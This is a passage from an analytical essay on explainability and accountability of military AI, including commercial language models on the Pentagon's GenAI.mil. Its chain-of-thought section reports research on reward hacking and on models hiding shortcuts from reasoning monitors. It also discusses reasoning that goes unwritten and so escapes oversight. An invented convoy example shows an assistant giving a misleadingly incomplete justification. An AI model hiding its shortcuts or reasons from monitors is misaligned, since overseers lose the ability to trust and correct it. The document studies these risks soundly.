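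Marijan proposes that armed forces assign accountability continuously. They would identify who is responsible for designing, testing, deploying and maintaining a system, and re-evaluate the system after every update. Vendors would have to document known limitations and biases, and the buyer would check their claims, since vendors can game their own certification. These steps don't require an interpretable model, but someone has to keep the list of responsible people up to date.

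The law also separates state responsibility from individual criminal responsibility, which the philosophical argument tends to combine. A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual committed a crime. Criminal courts generally require intent or, under some rules, recklessness, so an honest mistake after reasonable checks is usually not a crime, whether or not AI was involved. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) examines the legal consequences of basing a strike on inaccurate intelligence, using Minab as the case. UN investigators concluded that American forces had acted recklessly before that strike, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Because recklessness concerns how people behaved, investigators can often judge it without explaining a model.

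Explanations can affect such judgements by changing what people knew. If one of the supplier's engineers had drawn a saliency map the previous summer, seen the snow highlighted and filed the picture away, that file would be strong evidence that the supplier knew about the problem. This gives suppliers an incentive not to look for faults, because a record of what they find could be used against them. A contract can remove much of this incentive by making the tests compulsory, so that skipping them is a breach.

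### When the operator saw the explanation

Suppose the analyst's screen had shown an outline around the snowy road, beside the label "armoured". The supplier could argue that its product displayed a warning and the analyst ignored it. Commanders might also welcome this argument, because it shifts the blame to the analyst, who had no say in the design, the purchase or the time limit.

The argument looks less fair given the numbers from the earlier example. Of 100 alerts, 40 came from snowy ground, and 15 of those were wrong. If the software had outlined the snow in all 40, the label would still have been correct in 25 of them, so the outline did not show that the label was wrong. It seems like an obvious warning afterwards because the investigators know what happened to the lorry.

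But the analyst couldn't accept the more likely answer either, because a 15-in-40 chance that the vehicle is civilian is far too high for a strike without another check. The inquiry should ask whether the analyst had been taught what an outline around the ground meant, had a second camera or another source to consult, had time to use it, and could refuse the label without being punished. An analyst who had all of these and skipped the check bears much of the blame. If the analyst had eight seconds and one screen, whoever organised the work that way bears more of the blame, particularly since automation bias is well known.

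An explanation can also protect the operator. If the software had wrongly outlined the pipe on the lorry and the analyst had taken it for a gun barrel, a screen recording would show that the display was misleading. Without the recording, the analyst would look careless for accepting the label on a farm lorry. Investigators would need the outline the analyst saw, because a method that uses random samples may draw a different one when rerun.

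### Transparency for operators, secrecy for outsiders

Marijan's *Through a Glass, Darkly* finds that armed forces are more likely to adopt voluntary measures that give operators a general understanding of a system than measures that fully address accountability. One example is a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and 54 states had endorsed by the time Marijan wrote. It says that methods, data sources and documents should be transparent to, and auditable by, a state's own "relevant defense personnel", but it does not ask states to open them to anyone else.

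Marijan relies mainly on policies, diplomatic statements and other research, which are better evidence of what armed forces promise than of what they do. But the finding is plausible, because an operator who understands a system can use it better, while an outside audit may bring blame on the organisation and reveal its weaknesses to an enemy. Marijan also quotes an Israeli colonel who used an AI system and was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability". The colonel wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process without knowing what every "neuron" did. With good traceability, which the Pentagon's principles also call for, people could answer the first five questions in the invented inquiry, but only if they had access to the records.

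Secrecy determines who can see an explanation. An explanation of the lorry's label could reveal how sharp the drone's camera is and how to hide a tank from the detector. Military investigators might see all of it, a parliamentary committee might get a closed briefing, and the driver's family might get a short summary. Sullivan argues in the newsletter Daily Planet that classification and state-secret privileges shield military AI from the public scrutiny and lawsuits that follow failures of civilian AI. Sullivan therefore wants new forms of oversight and constraints built in at the design stage.

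The Minab inquiry shows how little may reach the public. The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN. In July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings and a plan to prevent a repetition. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. In September a UN mission published its own conclusions, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold back its report until after the November midterm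 elections. No version appears to be public as of early December, so there is no official account of what part, if any, software played.

Outsiders can still study the results of strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. It reports that civilian harm increased when the military introduced AI, and finds no evidence that AI reduced harm. Such investigations are a useful check on official claims that AI makes strikes more precise. But they can't easily establish that AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time, and the records needed to separate these causes are mostly secret.

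Governments could release more information without revealing much that is sensitive. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for rigorous reviews after strikes and greater transparency, while accepting that sensitive operational information needs protection. After the invented strike, the ministry could publish the detector's version history, the conditions it was tested in, and the finding that the ground had caused its error. If mentioning snow would help an enemy, the ministry could withhold that detail until it had replaced the model.

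Publishing a saliency map would be less informative than it looks. People who can't run the model can't check whether the map accurately reflects how the model worked, and the ministry could choose whichever map supported its account. It would be better to give an independent examiner a security clearance, the stored model and the original frame, and to publish the examiner's conclusions.

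## What explanations from commercial language models are worth

An investigator who has the stored vehicle detector can replace the snow with bare ground and see the score fall. A commercial language model is harder to examine this way, because its output is text and its supplier usually keeps the weights private. But anyone can ask it to explain a recommendation and get a fluent answer in seconds. The model produces that explanation as it produces all its text, by picking likely words, so the explanation may not match what led to the recommendation.

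### Why attribution methods fit text poorly

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The vehicle detector produces one score to explain for each vehicle, while a 300-word reply comes from roughly 400 choices, each depending on the ones before it.

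Suppose a planning assistant writes "Send the convoy by the northern route". A developer with the weights could use integrated gradients on the word "northern" and find that "bridge", in the officer's question, raised its probability. This wouldn't show how the model combined the bridge with the weight of the lorries. It would also leave out anything the model learned about roads in training, because the method scores only the words in the question. And the model might have given the same advice as "Avoid the valley", where an attribution for "northern" wouldn't apply.

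Masking single words also works badly, since it leaves broken sentences, but masking whole documents is more promising. If the officer attached four documents, a tester could treat each one as a feature and calculate Shapley values from 16 combinations. Most models pick tokens partly at random, so the tester might run each combination ten times and record how often the assistant recommended the northern route. That takes 160 runs and doesn't require access to the weights. It shows which documents affected the recommendation, but not how, or which sentences in them mattered.

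### What suppliers offer instead

| Explanation | How it works | What a buyer without the weights gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | Search software adds passages to the question, and the model refers to them in its answer | The references, and the documents if the buyer holds them | A real source may not support the claim |
| Written reasoning | The model writes out steps before it answers | Often a summary, sometimes the full text | The steps may leave out what decided the answer |
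| Study of the internal workings | Researchers record and alter the signals between the network's layers | Whatever the supplier chooses to report | It needs the weights, and results may not carry over to another model |

A citation is evidence for a claim but only loosely explains why the model made it. The model might recommend a route for one reason and then cite a document that happens to support the same route. An officer may not mind, since a well-supported recommendation is useful however the model reached it.

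Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is usually called *chain of thought*. Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, these steps can affect the answer, because the model calculates each new token from the text so far. But the network also does a great deal of arithmetic for every token, and the results need not appear in the written steps.

The reasoning on the officer's screen may not be the full text either. Suppliers worry about *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on the output of theirs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats exact reasoning traces as something to protect. In *Massive Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, one user complained that the detailed reasoning of Google's Gemini models had vanished from AI Studio, a tool for developers. The complaint illustrates the risk that a supplier can withdraw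 the display after a buyer has tested it. A ministry that wants the full text therefore has to secure it by contract, like other access to the model.

Researchers who study a model's internal workings often start with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the network's internal signals. It might learn to predict whether a passage describes a military or a civilian site. If it succeeds, the network contains that information but may not use it. The researchers therefore suppress or strengthen the signal and see whether the output changes, which is the kind of test DARPA wants from AI Forge. With the planning assistant, they might look for a signal that responds to whichever option is listed first. If the recommendation changed when they suppressed that signal, the order of the list had influenced it.

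A buyer without the weights can't do any of this. It could ask the supplier to do the work and show the results to a cleared examiner. It could also study an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but it wouldn't learn much about the closed model its staff use.

### Commercial models in military use

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By early January it had logged more than 800,000 users, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. By July it had logged almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley's (2026) *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. On 31 August the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, describes the expansion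 as a push to bring AI deeper into everyday work.

All three products are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT Mil is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can set it up for repeated tasks such as travel forms. Officials have also used the platform to draft reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). For most of these tasks, checking the output matters more than explaining it. A clerk who knows the travel rules can see whether a form is right. A report to Congress is riskier, because several readers could miss an invented figure in a fluent paragraph.

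Decision support is a more serious use. The department's Agent Network project is developing AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the project as development and experimentation, so it isn't clear how much of it commanders use in operations.

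Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention plans to put Grok on classified networks as well, and argue that such systems will filter the options a commander sees. Their essay has no data, but it points to a limit of every kind of explanation covered here. A commander who is given a good reason for preferring one route to another learns nothing about a third route that the software left out.

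With agents, a buyer can also ask for a log of each document the agent opened, each search it ran and each calculation it sent to another program. This log may be the most useful thing to ask for. Ordinary software writes it, so the agent can't misdescribe its work there. If the agent cites a bridge survey but the log shows that it never opened the file, the citation is worthless as an account of how the agent worked, though the survey may still support the claim.

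Anthropic's Claude is absent from the platform because of the dispute over contract terms. On 6 March 2026 the Pentagon ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026), a period that ended on 2 September. Claude was reportedly used inside Maven at the start of the Iran war, a week before the order. In August a judge in San Francisco found one of the government's designations of Anthropic unlawful, but another rested on a different law (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). An appeals court upheld that second designation on 25 September (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon's analysts would have to relearn, for Claude's replacement, anything they had learned about when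 to doubt Claude's explanations.

### Whether written reasoning can be relied on

Most research on written reasoning is about catching misbehaviour, such as a model planning to cheat on a task. This is narrower than fidelity, because a model's written reasoning could reveal a plan to cheat and still misdescribe why the model preferred one route to another. Even so, this research is the best available guide to how much written reasoning reveals.

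OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. OpenAI's measure multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the test data and the code for the score, so a defence laboratory could repeat the tests on any model that shows it the full reasoning.

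Researchers from several leading AI companies and safety groups had already warned that this advantage might not last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the method promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. It could fail if a model learned to shape its written reasoning for whoever is reading, or became able to complete a task without writing its reasoning down.

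#### Can models control what their reasoning shows?

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested the first possibility. The researchers tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain relevant words. The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often the reasoning included a statement that it was breaking the instruction, but continued to break it. Telling models that they were being monitored raised these rates only slightly.

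This was reassuring, but obeying an odd instruction about lowercase letters is quite different from hiding a motive. The 13 models may not have covered the full range either. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, controls its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody had noticed because the test didn't exist when the model came out.

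#### Google's accidental experiment

Training can also teach a model to leave things out. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, and it sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the job, such as code written only to pass the tests. In one small training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run wasn't part of any product. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives the results:

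- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose those features track the number of shortcuts the model takes. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The number the model admitted would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number it took silently would rise from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the model by counting only its admissions would conclude that shortcuts had fallen by about a tenth, although they had risen by about a quarter.

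Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty did not take the reasoning into account. Mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. This was still one small run, and a different model might respond more or less strongly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the finding as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

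A defence ministry could make the same mistake deliberately. Suppose testers found the planning assistant writing "the northern route is listed first, so I'll start there", and the ministry had the supplier train the model not to reason like that. The model would probably stop writing the sentence but might still start with whichever route is listed first, and the ministry would have lost its easiest way of noticing this.

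#### Why the problem may grow

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied what makes reasoning harder to monitor. They followed two proxies through a model's development: how well the model performs without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes.

Performance without written reasoning improved as *perplexity* fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in ordinary text:

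$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of eight means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable, but it also reduces their need to write their steps down. Some changes to network design had a similar effect.

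Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote could increase a model's control over its reasoning. In the March result, however, reinforcement learning cut one small open model's control by more than a factor of ten. Both findings may be right, since the effect could depend on the model and on what the training rewards, but the March result is now less reassuring. OpenAI calls the two proxies imperfect and still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

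Other evidence supports this. In its system card for Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI says that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further results linking low perplexity to unwritten reasoning and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design in which signals can pass through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. With this design, the model can do more of its work without writing it down.

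Readers have less and less reason to assume that a model's explanation is accurate, but none of this proves that a particular explanation is false. A model that can plan a route without writing out the steps may still write them out accurately.

Developers may be able to train models to produce more revealing reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become less revealing, one of them through training against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded. However, reasoning can predict an answer without giving the real reason for it, as when a model writes "I will recommend the northern route" without saying why.

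### An invented example: the convoy

Twelve fuel lorries, each weighing 38 tonnes, have to reach a depot. A logistics officer gives the planning assistant a folder of documents and asks whether the lorries should take the northern or southern route. The assistant replies: "Take the northern route. Its bridge carries 40 tonnes, the road is clear of snow, and the journey takes three hours instead of four." It cites a bridge survey and a weather forecast.

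The reply is clear and sounds right. The officer spends ten minutes with the documents.

| Claim | Check | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge carries 40 tonnes | Read the whole entry in the survey | True for one vehicle at a time, and each crossing takes five minutes |
| The road is clear of snow | Look for a newer forecast | The cited one is two days old, and today's predicts snow overnight |
| The northern route takes three hours | Redo the sum | 120 km at 40 km/h is three hours, but 12 separate crossings add about another hour |
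| The southern route takes four hours | Find a source, since the assistant cites none | The map gives 160 km, so four hours is correct |

The northern route is no longer faster and now carries a risk of snow, so the officer sends the convoy south. Both citations were real, and both documents contained what the assistant claimed, but the assistant had left out important information. To find the omissions, someone had to read past the cited line and check the documents the assistant hadn't mentioned. A display that showed only the two supporting passages would have made the bad recommendation look better.

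These checks don't reveal why the assistant chose the northern route. Asking it again would only give the officer more text from the same model. A tester can learn more by changing the question. Suppose the tester asks it in 20 fresh sessions, listing the northern route first in ten and second in the other ten. The assistant recommends the northern route nine times when it is listed first and three times when it is listed second. If the order made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 50 such experiments. Yet every time the assistant recommends the northern route, it mentions the bridge and the snow but never the order of the list.

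The tester has shown, without access to the model's weights or full reasoning, that the stated reason leaves out something that affected the choice. An officer planning tonight's convoy has no time to run 20 sessions, so testers should do this before the assistant goes into use. The testers could then tell officers to list the options in both orders and be suspicious if the recommendation changes.

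Officers can also guard against missing options by writing down the routes they know before they read the reply. If neither the question nor the assistant mentioned an eastern road, checking the cited documents would not reveal it. Writing the list takes a minute or two and works with any model.

The source checks require the officer to have the documents and the time to read them, which is easy with four documents. An agent that has searched 5,000 intelligence reports might cite six, and a person could check those six but not the other 4,994. Testers could plant a few contradictory reports in a trial collection and count how often the agent mentions them. This would at least give officers an idea of how much the agent tends to leave out.

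### What happens when the model changes

The Pentagon wants suppliers to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of public release. So far deployment has been slower. In June OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived at the end of August, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing beforehand. Later versions of a product already on the platform may be deployed faster.

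A new version of the assistant can make earlier test results obsolete even if it looks the same to users. Suppose testers checked the citations in 59 of the assistant's answers and found that all of them supported the claims. By the calculation used earlier for saliency maps, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of that version's answers had bad citations. The next version might cite more accurately, or it might start citing documents it hasn't opened, and the ministry couldn't tell which from the old result.

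If each generation of models can do more reasoning without writing it down, a test on last year's model will tend to overstate how much this year's written reasoning reveals. A ministry should therefore be less willing to apply old results to a new model for written reasoning than for citations, which a more capable model could well handle better.

Retesting each new version is practical if a central team does it. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to check the citations in one answer, checking 59 answers takes about 20 hours. Three suppliers that each issue a new version every two months would produce 18 versions a year, which would take one person about 350 hours, or nine weeks, to check. That is little work for a platform with over a million users, but too much to expect of any single unit. The test questions would have to stay secret, because suppliers might otherwise train on them, and the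 analysts would need to replace any that leaked.

The ministry could also keep the old version available until the new one has passed. Officers drafting travel forms could switch to the new model at once, since they can see their own mistakes, while planners who rely on the assistant's reasons could wait a few weeks. But the planners would be using a less capable model in the meantime, and a department that ranks suppliers by how quickly they deliver new models may be reluctant to accept the delay.
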